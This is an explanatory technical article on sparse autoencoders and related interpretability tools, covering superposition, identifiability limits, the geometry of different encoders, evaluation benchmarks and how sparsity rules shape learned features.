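# Architectural assumptions in sparse autoencoders and related interpretability tools

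## How sparse dictionaries break a model's activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a topic, a part of speech, or a bug in a piece of code. Crosscoders apply the same idea to several models or layers at once, and transcoders imitate what a component of the network computes. All three belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behavior by its inner workings. Researchers now build these tools in large numbers. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from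 270 million parameters to 27 billion.

The form of each of these tools builds in an assumption, or architectural prior, about how the network stores information. If the prior is wrong, the tool still returns a list of directions, often a tidy one. Findings that come from the tool's constraints rather than from the network are artifacts.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries each one through a stack of layers. After every layer each token has a vector of d numbers, with d usually in the thousands. This vector is the activation, x. One might hope that each of the d numbers, or neurons, tracks one concept. In language models that seems to be rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and they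 look for concepts in directions instead, that is, in weighted combinations of neurons. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_M f_M

where f₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁ is how strongly it is present. The features may be very complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. A "true feature" is then a variable that the network represents, and outside synthetic data nobody has the list of them.

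Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Several models, for instance, place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and most work with SAEs assumes it. Whether the hypothesis appears to hold also depends on which feature researchers look for. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers on the activations could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but could tell "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

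If features are directions in a d-dimensional activation space, a network can represent more than d of them. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network represented more than two, in directions that overlapped. Because of the overlap, one active feature can make others appear weakly active, but rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) filters out much of the noise. They call this arrangement superposition. If large models do the same, recovering the features from an activation means solving d equations in far more than d unknowns. Such a system has no unique solution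 in general, and recovery is feasible only because few of the unknowns are nonzero at once.

### The equations and the choices inside them

An SAE attempts that recovery in two steps:

z = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function g that sets most of the results to zero. What remains is the code z. It has one entry per latent, and there are usually many more latents than there are neurons in x. The decoder then multiplies each active latent by its own column of W_dec and adds the columns up to give x̂, the reconstruction. A latent therefore has two directions, an encoder row that detects and a decoder column that writes, and the set of decoder columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts everything to lower

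loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity cost of z)

In the original design, the sparsity term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the active latents' magnitudes, weighted by λ. Designers usually fix the decoder columns at length one. Otherwise, an SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its latents and lengthening its columns to match. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

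All this is a fast approximation to an older technique, sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse code separately for each x. An SAE replaces the search with a single layer of arithmetic, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, doubt that one nearly linear layer is expressive enough to find the codes that the search would. So the encoder is itself a restriction on what can come out. A designer has to settle at least six things:

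| Choice | Options in use |
|---|---|
| Activation function g | ReLU; JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a learned threshold; TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents |
| Sparsity rule | L1 penalty; a penalty on the number of active latents; exactly k per input, or k on average across a batch (BatchTopK) |
| Width | From a few hundred latents to many millions |
| Weight sharing | Separate encoder and decoder, or tied weights, where one matrix is the transpose of the other |
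| What to reconstruct | The activation; the activation at several nested dictionary sizes (Matryoshka SAEs); a component's output (transcoders) |
| Which inputs share a code | One layer of one model; several layers, or two models (crosscoders) |

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that SAEs with different encoders are not interchangeable, because each can isolate only concepts arranged the way its encoder assumes. A very small example shows why even a careful designer cannot avoid making some assumption.

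### Red triangles

Suppose a network represents colored shapes, each either red or blue and either a triangle or a square. The activation for each shape is the sum of a color direction and a shape direction, so a red triangle's activation is red + triangle. The four directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other.

Suppose one dictionary has four latents for the attributes red, blue, triangle and square. A red triangle activates two of them, each at strength 1. Another dictionary has four latents for the conjunctions red triangle, red square, blue triangle and blue square. Decoder columns in both dictionaries must have length one, so the "red triangle" column is (red + triangle)/√2, and that latent alone reconstructs a red triangle at strength √2. Both dictionaries have the same width and reconstruct every object perfectly, but the conjunction dictionary is sparser. It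 uses one active latent per object instead of two, and its L1 penalty is 1.41 instead of 2. With m attributes per object, the L1 penalty is √m for the conjunction dictionary and m for the attribute dictionary, so the gap grows with m.

The activations do not uniquely determine the attribute directions. Adding any vector to both colors and subtracting it from both shapes leaves every sum unchanged. Reconstruction error therefore cannot explain why an SAE learns one dictionary over another here.

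*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) raised the concern that an L1 penalty rewards latents for common combinations of features, which may use up capacity and leave rarer features with no latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the "red triangle" version of this concern to Wattenberg and Viégas (2024). *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a two-dimensional toy network trained on two pairs of features. The network stored each pair as opposite ends of one axis, so objects with one feature from each pair fell between the axes. In the first test, both features of an object had the same strength. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one learned any individual feature, and everything else the five learned was a combination of two features.

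When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs recovered the pairs even more cleanly, which surprised the experimenters. The sparsity penalty explains this result. With strengths a and b, the penalty is a + b for the attribute code and √2 times the larger strength for a code along the diagonals. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these average 1 and 0.94, so the diagonal code has a slightly lower penalty. The experimenters also tried showing single attributes 75% of the time. The average penalty should then be lower for the attribute code, at 0.63 compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. More SAEs did find the attributes, but some still did not. The remaining misses look like training failures, since the objective now favors the attributes on this idealized geometry.

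People disagree about whether any of this counts as an error. In the comments under Anders and colleagues' post, one reader pointed out that the activations contain no information about which axes the experimenters had in mind, and that an SAE that finds four usable directions has succeeded. Anders largely agreed that the first dataset's real features were not the ones he had wanted.

The two descriptions differ in what the rest of the network can do with them. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares a code with one neuron per color-and-shape pair to a code with separate neurons for colors and shapes. With the pair code, a later neuron can use a weighted sum to pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, which is impossible with the separate code. Olah also warns that a linear classifier trained on the activations (a probe) will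 find "red" in the pair code, even though that code has no red feature. What later layers can compute from the activations would show which description is correct, but the SAE loss has no term for it.

The example is also unusually favorable to conjunctions. Two colors and two shapes give four attributes and four pairs, but ten of each give twenty attributes and a hundred pairs, too many pairs for a dictionary of limited width. Each pair also becomes rarer, appearing in one object in a hundred, while each attribute appears in one in ten. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features as the pairs grow rarer. Objects that appear alone also favor separate features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree stands by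 itself, when the speaker needs a second word, "nosidewalk", to remove the sidewalk.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The tie between dictionaries is a special case of a general result that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement means learning, from unlabeled data, a representation in which each number follows one underlying factor, such as the position or color of an object. For any two or more independent factors with a joint probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations blend every factor into every other but leave the distribution unchanged. For example, two independent Gaussian variables can form a round cloud of points, and rotating it by 45 degrees blends the variables but leaves the cloud the same. The original and blended factors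 can therefore produce identical data, so a method that uses only the data must give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one.

The paper's experiments support this. Across 12,000 trained models, covering six methods and seven image datasets, random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the good runs without labels.

The theorem implies that an SAE needs some assumption to choose among possible sets of features, but not that SAEs must fail. Locatello and colleagues allow data to be generated from factors in any way, and they say that real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. An SAE makes two strong assumptions, a linear decoder and a sparse code. With sparsity, the theorem no longer strictly applies, because it assumes that the factors have a density, and a variable that is exactly zero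 most of the time has none. Intuitively, sparse data cluster along their axes, so a rotation that would leave a round cloud looking the same is easy to detect.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that enough random samples, each built from k of m features, almost always have only one sparse code, up to relabeling and rescaling. Their formula gives about 3 × 10²⁶ samples for a thousand features with ten active at a time and a 1% risk of failure. Fewer may be enough, but no training set comes near that number.

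Peng and colleagues prove a broader uniqueness result. Suppose each activation is an exact sum of at most K features out of M, small groups of feature directions are never close to redundant, and the inputs cover every combination of K features at freely varying strengths. Then no other well-behaved dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than K latents at a time, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K. The colored shapes violate the condition on inputs in two ways, because red never occurs with blue and the strengths never vary. Features that always occur together also violate it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The theorem also measures sparsity by the number of active latents, so it does not rule out wrong directions that have a lower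 L1 penalty, as in the test with independent strengths.

Language is surely richer than four colored shapes, which is a reason for some optimism, but nobody has checked feature by feature whether it is rich enough. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) judge in *Feature Hedging* that SAEs on language models almost certainly have fewer latents than there are features to represent. Nelson and colleagues add that even with a perfectly fixed dictionary, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They therefore treat agreement between independent training runs as a minimum requirement, which SAEs often fail to meet.

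### Measuring a dictionary without an answer key

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers score SAEs with indirect measures. The colored shapes make it easy to check what each measure can detect.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x inside it. It equals (H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. For example, if H_orig is 2.0, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the score is 0.95. Zeroing a whole layer damages predictions so badly that the score can be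 high even when the reconstruction makes the model substantially less capable. Attributes and conjunctions both get perfect scores on these two measures.

To produce an automated interpretability score, a language model reads passages that activate a latent, writes a description of the latent, and uses that description to predict which new passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that this establishes a correlation but does not show what the latent does in the model. The score would not distinguish the two dictionaries either, because "red triangle" is no harder to describe than "red".

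Sparse probing starts from a concept that people have labeled in advance. It picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a linear classifier on those alone. With k = 1, the attribute dictionary identifies red objects perfectly, while the best conjunction latent misses the red squares and reaches 75% accuracy on a balanced set. With k = 2, the conjunction dictionary also identifies red objects perfectly.

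Causal editing tests whether changing a latent changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. The RAVEL test, for example, copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Its score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves other attributes. With the attribute dictionary, copying only the color latents from a blue square can turn a red triangle blue. The conjunction dictionary can't produce a blue triangle this way because its "blue square" latent carries color and shape together.

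*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines these tests, apart from explained variance, into one suite and adds four more. One measures absorption, in which a specific latent keeps a more general one from firing. Another measures whether suppressing latents removes a model's knowledge of biology. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from confusing, say, profession with gender. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents for one class and checks whether classifiers for the other classes still work.

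Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on middle layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Previously, most designers had judged a new SAE by how well it reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could score perfectly on that test with one latent per input and explain nothing, which is an extreme version of the red triangle example. In their results, better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but were much better at keeping concepts apart. Many of the scores also rise or fall with L0, so they advise training each design at several levels of sparsity. If designs are compared at only one level, a difference caused by sparsity can look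 like a difference in design.

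## What shape of concept each encoder can detect

Two SAEs can have the same sparsity and reconstruction error while their latents fire on differently shaped regions of activation space. A latent tracks a concept cleanly only if it fires on all the activations that carry the concept and on no others, so the shape of its region limits which concepts it can track this way. Hindupur and colleagues derive that shape from the encoder's formula. They define a concept as a set of activations, such as all those that nouns produce. This definition is looser than one that treats a feature as a direction that adds to other directions.

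### The encoder as a projection

Write v for the pre-activation W_enc x + b_enc, the encoder's result before the nonlinear function g. For the common designs, g amounts to replacing v with the closest point in some set S of permitted codes:

g(v) = the point π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every code without negative entries. TopK further restricts S to codes with at most k nonzero entries. If v is (0.9, 0.5, −0.2), ReLU returns (0.9, 0.5, 0), and TopK with k = 1 returns (0.9, 0, 0). JumpReLU is a sum of two such projections. With threshold θ, it equals ReLU(v − θ) plus θ times an on-off step, which is a projection onto codes made of zeros and ones. With θ = 0.6, JumpReLU also returns (0.9, 0, 0) for this v.

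Training an SAE is then a two-level optimization. The outer level minimizes reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty over dictionaries and codes, as in sparse coding. The inner level requires each code to be the point of S closest to W_enc x + b_enc. Sparse coding has no inner level and can assign any code to any activation, so an SAE searches a smaller space, which is determined by the encoder's design.

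Hindupur and colleagues borrow the term "receptive field" from neuroscience to examine how the restriction affects a single latent. The receptive field is the set of activations for which the latent's value is positive.

### Half-spaces and wedges

A ReLU latent i fires when w_i · x + b_i > 0, where w_i is its encoder row. The boundary where the left side equals zero is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the latent fires everywhere on one side of it, however far out. This condition doesn't depend on any other latent. JumpReLU replaces the zero with a threshold, which shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. Receptive fields in both designs are therefore half-spaces, and a latent can match a concept exactly only if a single flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

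In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) state that one ReLU latent can isolate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept does not touch the convex hull of all other data. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. One latent therefore cannot isolate a concept that has other concepts on every side.

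TopK latents compete, so their regions depend on one another. Leave out the biases for a moment. A group of k latents wins when w_m · x ≥ w_q · x for every latent m in the group and every latent q outside it. Each comparison can be rewritten as (w_m − w_q) · x ≥ 0, which is a flat boundary through the origin, and with N latents there are k(N − k) of them. Doubling x doubles both sides of every comparison and changes none of the outcomes. The group therefore wins on a wedge that starts at the origin and widens outward, which Hindupur and colleagues call a hyperpyramid. Any one latent belongs to many possible winning groups, and its receptive field is the union of their wedges. A bias subtracted before the encoder only moves the tip of the wedges. (A separate bias inside the encoder would break the pattern, since the boundaries would no longer have to meet at one point.)

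So TopK can tell concepts apart by their angle as seen from that tip, but not by their distance from it. It also activates the same number of latents, k, on every input. Those k latents can span at most k dimensions. Since some concepts vary along one direction and others along dozens, a single k suits only concepts with a particular number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU can activate few latents on one concept and many on another.

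### Clusters that no line can separate

Hindupur and colleagues tested the half-space result on six round clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The cluster centers were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at distances alternating between 1 and 3. Each SAE had 128 latents. They scored every latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of points activating the latent that belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the latent) and equals 1 only if both are perfect.

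The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. The geometry explains most of this gap. The three outer centers form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, and the inner centers lie inside it. Any half-plane that contains an inner center therefore contains at least one outer center, so no half-plane can isolate an inner cluster. A cut straight across takes in the inner cluster and both of its outer neighbors, which gives a recall of 1, a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. A tilted cut could take in only one outer neighbor and score 0.67, so the trained SAEs fell short of the best available half-plane.

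TopK's top latents as a group had middling scores on both kinds of cluster, even though 60-degree gaps are easy to separate by angle and its best latent did capture the outer cluster. When the codes were dense, TopK reconstructed the data better than the other encoders, which Hindupur and colleagues attribute to its using two latents as a pair of axes for the whole plane. Two axes can reproduce any point without corresponding to any cluster. The receptive-field argument shows which regions a latent could have, but the region it learns depends on the training loss, which has no term for concepts.

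A concept can be present in the code even when every single latent scores low on it. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a plain-language summary of the work, describes the encoder as a filter that passes some geometries and entirely suppresses others. Zhang and colleagues found a milder limit when they looked at the inputs on which several latents fire together. On a surrounded cluster, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven, and that of a TopK SAE rose from 0.441 with one to 0.958 with three. Several half-spaces together can enclose a region that no single one can isolate. This works whenever the concept's hull contains no other data, so it still fails for a concept that forms a ring around another.

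The same method helped on real data, but unevenly. On image embeddings, five ReLU latents together raised the F1 for tench (a fish) from 0.446 to 0.768. On Yelp reviews, three latents raised the F1 for one-star sentences only from 0.541 to 0.590. Of fifteen image and review concepts, thirteen got their best ReLU score from a combination of latents, but twelve got their best overall score from a single TopK latent. This TopK result fits the geometry better than the toy one did, because competing latents already bound a TopK latent's region on several sides.

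### Clusters of different dimension

To test the second prediction, Hindupur and colleagues placed five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and had equal total variance, and each SAE had 512 latents. TopK by design used the same number of latents, k, on all five. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so the 6-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. The other designs passed 80% on nearly every cluster at nearly every setting by activating more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters.

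The exact threshold is less certain than the pattern because the team tried only powers of two for k, and each cluster's dimension was two less than a power of two. For the 62-dimensional cluster, they know only that 32 latents were too few and 64 were enough. A fixed set of k directions captures about k/62 of the variance of a round 62-dimensional cluster, so it would reach 80% near k = 50. Wherever the threshold is, no single k works equally well for clusters of 6 and 126 dimensions.

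### SpaDE and the data that suit it

To show that a designer can work in the other direction, from the data to the encoder, the team built an SAE for concepts that no line separates and that differ in dimension. SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, gives each latent a prototype w_i, which is a location in activation space, and computes

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …)

Sparsemax projects its input onto the codes that have no negative entries and sum to 1. It subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets any negative results to zero, so (0.9, 0.5, −0.2) becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0). The number of nonzero entries depends on the input. With two prototypes, only the nearer one fires if the squared distances differ by at least 1/λ, and otherwise both fire. Neighboring prototypes can surround a latent's prototype, so the latent's receptive field can be a compact patch. The training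 loss replaces the L1 penalty with a sum of z_i‖x − w_i‖², which draws active prototypes toward the data.

SpaDE latents reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer clusters, although SpaDE split one cluster into two. On the clusters of different dimension, the number of active latents tracked the true dimension almost exactly with one choice of settings.

The remaining experiments used trained networks. One was a small two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar with English word order, and the concepts were the parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. TopK needed a different k for each to bring the error below 5%. The setup favored the other encoders, because the team reported their best results from a range of settings but reused the regularization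 strength that had worked for SpaDE on the toy clusters.

The other network was DINOv2, a large vision model. The concepts were ten image classes, and each SAE had 200 latents, fewer than the activations' 768 dimensions. SpaDE again had the most selective latents, with a perfect F1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Some of its latents picked out dogs' ears, eyes and snouts. Groups of latents fired together across classes in all four SAEs, but in SpaDE this was limited to particular pairs.

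All four SAEs also processed each of an image's 261 tokens in isolation, which *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou, et al., 2026) identifies as a further assumption. Shuffling an image's patches does not change the ordinary SAE loss, so the loss does not favor a latent that covers a whole object over one with holes in it. The paper's version adds a penalty when neighboring patches have different codes. It recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2, its latents followed objects more closely, but reconstruction was somewhat worse.

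It is unclear how far SpaDE's results generalize, because the toy data suited it. SpaDE assumes that concepts are far apart in Euclidean distance, as round clusters around separate centers are. The toy data also included clusters that varied too much in dimension for any fixed k, and half of the clusters could not be individually isolated by a half-plane. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an illustration of designing for known geometry, not as the best SAE. They also note that their concepts were mutually exclusive, with each point belonging to one cluster and each image to one class.

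Features in superposition differ because several are present at once and their directions add. In the colored-shapes example from the previous section, SpaDE could place four prototypes exactly on red triangle, red square, blue triangle and blue square. With a large enough λ, each object would activate one latent at distance zero, so both the reconstruction error and the penalty would be zero. A latent for "red" would have to fire on both red triangles and red squares, but its prototype can't be at both points, so it would always incur some penalty. SpaDE's loss therefore favors latents for conjunctions such as "red triangle" more strongly than the L1 penalty does.

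Few tests have followed the original paper. *From States to Dynamics*, a 2026 paper by Cao, Hindupur and Ba, two of whom designed SpaDE, compared eight kinds of SAE on a transformer trained to play Othello. The task was to detect illegal moves by how far the model's activation jumps from one move to the next. With raw activations, the detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. With a gated SAE, the best of the eight, it did so about 75% of the time. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and their latents fire on half-spaces, the shape that SpaDE was meant to improve on. But detecting jumps is weak evidence about whether single latents match concepts. On language, *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that a sparsemax SAE reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small with less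 error than other designs. That supports using sparsemax for reconstruction but doesn't show whether concepts in language models are separated by distance.

### What a single pass cannot recover

ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE encoders all produce a code in one pass, which also assumes that one pass is enough to find a good code. Statisticians call replacing a separate search for each input with one trained encoder "amortization". The amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best sparse codes.

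O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap cannot be zero for an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU, even where a full search could recover every code. Their proof fits in a few steps:

1. Suppose a network stores N features in M dimensions, with M smaller than N. Present each feature alone at strength 1 and write the N latents' pre-activations as a row. This gives an N × N table.
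2. For the codes to be right, the diagonal entries must equal 1 and all others must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes them.
3. Now present features 1 and 2 together. The layer is linear, so their rows add. Latent 1 receives 1 plus whatever feature 2 contributed to it, and the total must still be 1. The contribution must therefore be exactly zero.
4. The same holds for every pair, so the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a table has rank N. But a linear map computed it from M-dimensional activations, so its rank is at most M, which is a contradiction.

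The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse combination. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with older results in which a one-layer encoder succeeds with high probability on typical inputs. An encoder that activates the right latents but gets their strengths slightly wrong may be good enough for interpretation, so the size of the errors in practice matters more than whether recovery is exact.

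The test used synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When both encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the codes from an encoder with a wide hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) had a correlation with the true codes about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder's. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. Given the true dictionary, a search run separately for each input produced the best codes of all.

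When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding still beat the SAE by more than 10%, but running a search with the SAE's finished dictionary was only about as accurate as using the SAE's own encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that replacing the encoder with a per-input search barely improved recovery, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. A weak encoder may therefore do most of its harm during training, by causing the SAE to learn a worse dictionary. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because with 5,000 latents, a classical dictionary-learning method without any such encoder also failed to find the right directions and recovered the features no better than SAEs did.

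O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small and computed automated interpretability scores for 500 latents from each. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and sparse coding. If the amortization gap were what made latents hard to interpret, sparse coding should have scored highest. O'Neill and colleagues attribute its low score to poor training, which is plausible because it also had the highest reconstruction error of the three. They don't explain why the MLP encoder scored higher than the others.

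There is also a principled reason to keep the encoder weak. A later layer of the language model begins by applying a linear map to the activation, just as an SAE encoder does, so a more powerful encoder might extract information that the model never uses. O'Neill and colleagues respond that limiting the encoder to one layer is too strict, because the activation is itself the product of many layers of attention and nonlinear computation. Interpretability scores are only correlational, so they cannot settle this disagreement.

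### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching-pursuit SAEs have no encoder matrix and go back to encoding each activation with a short search. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) took the procedure from signal processing in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The search starts with the whole activation as the residual, finds the decoder column with the largest inner product with the residual, subtracts that column's contribution and repeats with what is left.

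A two-dimensional example shows the benefit of matching pursuit. Let the dictionary have the columns f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and f₃ = (0, 1), and let the activation be 4f₁ + f₃ = (4, 1). Its inner products with the three columns are 4, 3.8 and 1. An encoder that keeps the two largest in one pass picks f₁ and f₂, because f₂ resembles f₁. Matching pursuit picks f₁ at strength 4 and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 1). The inner products are now 0, 0.6 and 1, so it picks f₃ and reconstructs the activation exactly. An ordinary SAE could learn encoder rows that avoid this confusion, but by the rank argument it cannot avoid all such confusions at once.

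The procedure is greedy, so an early mistake stays in the code. If the strength of f₁ is lowered from 4 to 2, the activation becomes (2, 1), and its inner products with f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 2, 2.2 and 1. Matching pursuit now selects f₂ first, although f₂ is not present, and then a small amount of f₁. It never selects f₃.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the column just subtracted, a property that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces to the original algorithm of 1993. The architecture therefore suits features that come in levels, where a general concept such as "animal" and a specific one such as "dog" have perpendicular directions, while siblings such as "dog" and "cat" may overlap. Costa and colleagues tested this on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged children into their parents'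 directions. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but pushed siblings away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the overlap between siblings, as long as that overlap was not too large. As with SpaDE, the test data had the geometry that the new encoder assumes, and Costa and colleagues say the encoder may do poorly on flat or entangled concepts.

On four vision models, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance than the other designs at the same sparsity. On CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space, ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents for images alone or text alone, while many matching-pursuit latents responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that once the early steps have removed what is specific to images or text, later steps can find what the two share. A linear encoder would not be able to detect such features, because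 the residual is a nonlinear function of the activation.

The gain in explained variance is weaker evidence than it looks. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated or hierarchical, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. Matching-pursuit SAEs exploited the overlap between features to lower their reconstruction error without learning the features themselves. Each extra step can fit whatever remains in the residual, including remnants of features for which the dictionary has no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that matching-pursuit SAEs also reconstruct language model activations well but score poorly on SAEBench. They suspect that more expressive encoders overfit easily in general, which would explain why the simple linear encoder has been so hard to beat despite its proven gap. Their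 synthetic features are linear by construction, so the benchmark cannot show whether matching pursuit finds the nonlinear features that Costa and colleagues had in mind. Matryoshka SAEs, which use an ordinary one-pass encoder, did best on the linear features even though their reconstruction was comparatively poor.

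## How the rule for sparsity decides which features appear

SAEs with a simple one-pass encoder differ in how they choose which latents stay active. Each rule builds in an assumption about how many features an input contains, or how strong a feature must be to count. This assumption affects the dictionary as well as the codes, because the SAE learns both under the same rule.

### Four rules applied to one input

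Suppose an encoder computes pre-activations of 2.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3 for four latents. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the decoder columns are orthogonal and that each positive pre-activation equals the true strength of that latent's feature.

| Rule | Resulting code | Assumption about the input |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty with λ = 1 | (1.5, 0.4, 0, 0) | Any number of features, but none weaker than 0.5 |
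| JumpReLU with thresholds 0.5, 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 | (2.0, 0, 0.4, 0) | Any number of features, each with its own minimum strength |
| TopK with k = 2 | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | Two features on every input |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) | Two features on average, and more where pre-activations are larger |

A ReLU alone would keep all three positive numbers. The L1 penalty changes the result indirectly, by training the encoder to output smaller values. JumpReLU doesn't change the values it keeps. Here it drops the second latent's 0.9 because that latent has learned a high threshold, but it keeps the weaker 0.4.

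TopK keeps the two largest pre-activations, whatever else the input contains. A ReLU then sets any negative ones to zero, so a large k can leave fewer than k latents active. BatchTopK instead ranks pre-activations across a whole batch of inputs. If the batch also contains a second input with pre-activations 1.6, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.2, keeping an average of two per input means keeping the four largest of the eight numbers. Three of these belong to the second input, so the first keeps only its 2.0. After training, one fixed threshold for all latents replaces the ranking, so an input's code no longer depends on the rest of its batch.

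TopK makes the strictest assumption, that every input has the same number of active features, and the previous section showed that it handles concepts of unequal dimension poorly. BatchTopK relaxes the assumption by fixing only the average number across a batch, while the L1 penalty and JumpReLU don't fix the number.

### Why the L1 penalty makes weak features vanish

The first row of the table follows from a short calculation. Let a be the true strength of one feature and z the value that the SAE reports for it. With squared error and a decoder column of length one, this latent contributes

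loss = (a − z)² + λz

The slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which equals zero at z = a − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best permitted choice is zero, so

z = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 1, reporting the first feature at its full strength of 2.0 incurs a penalty of 2.0. Reporting it at 1.5 adds an error of 0.25 but lowers the penalty to 1.5, for a total of 1.75. The penalty takes the same 0.5 from every feature, which removes a quarter of the strongest, more than half of the second and all of the third. A smaller λ would keep the third feature but would also let more noise through. λ therefore controls both which features the SAE reports and how much it understates them.

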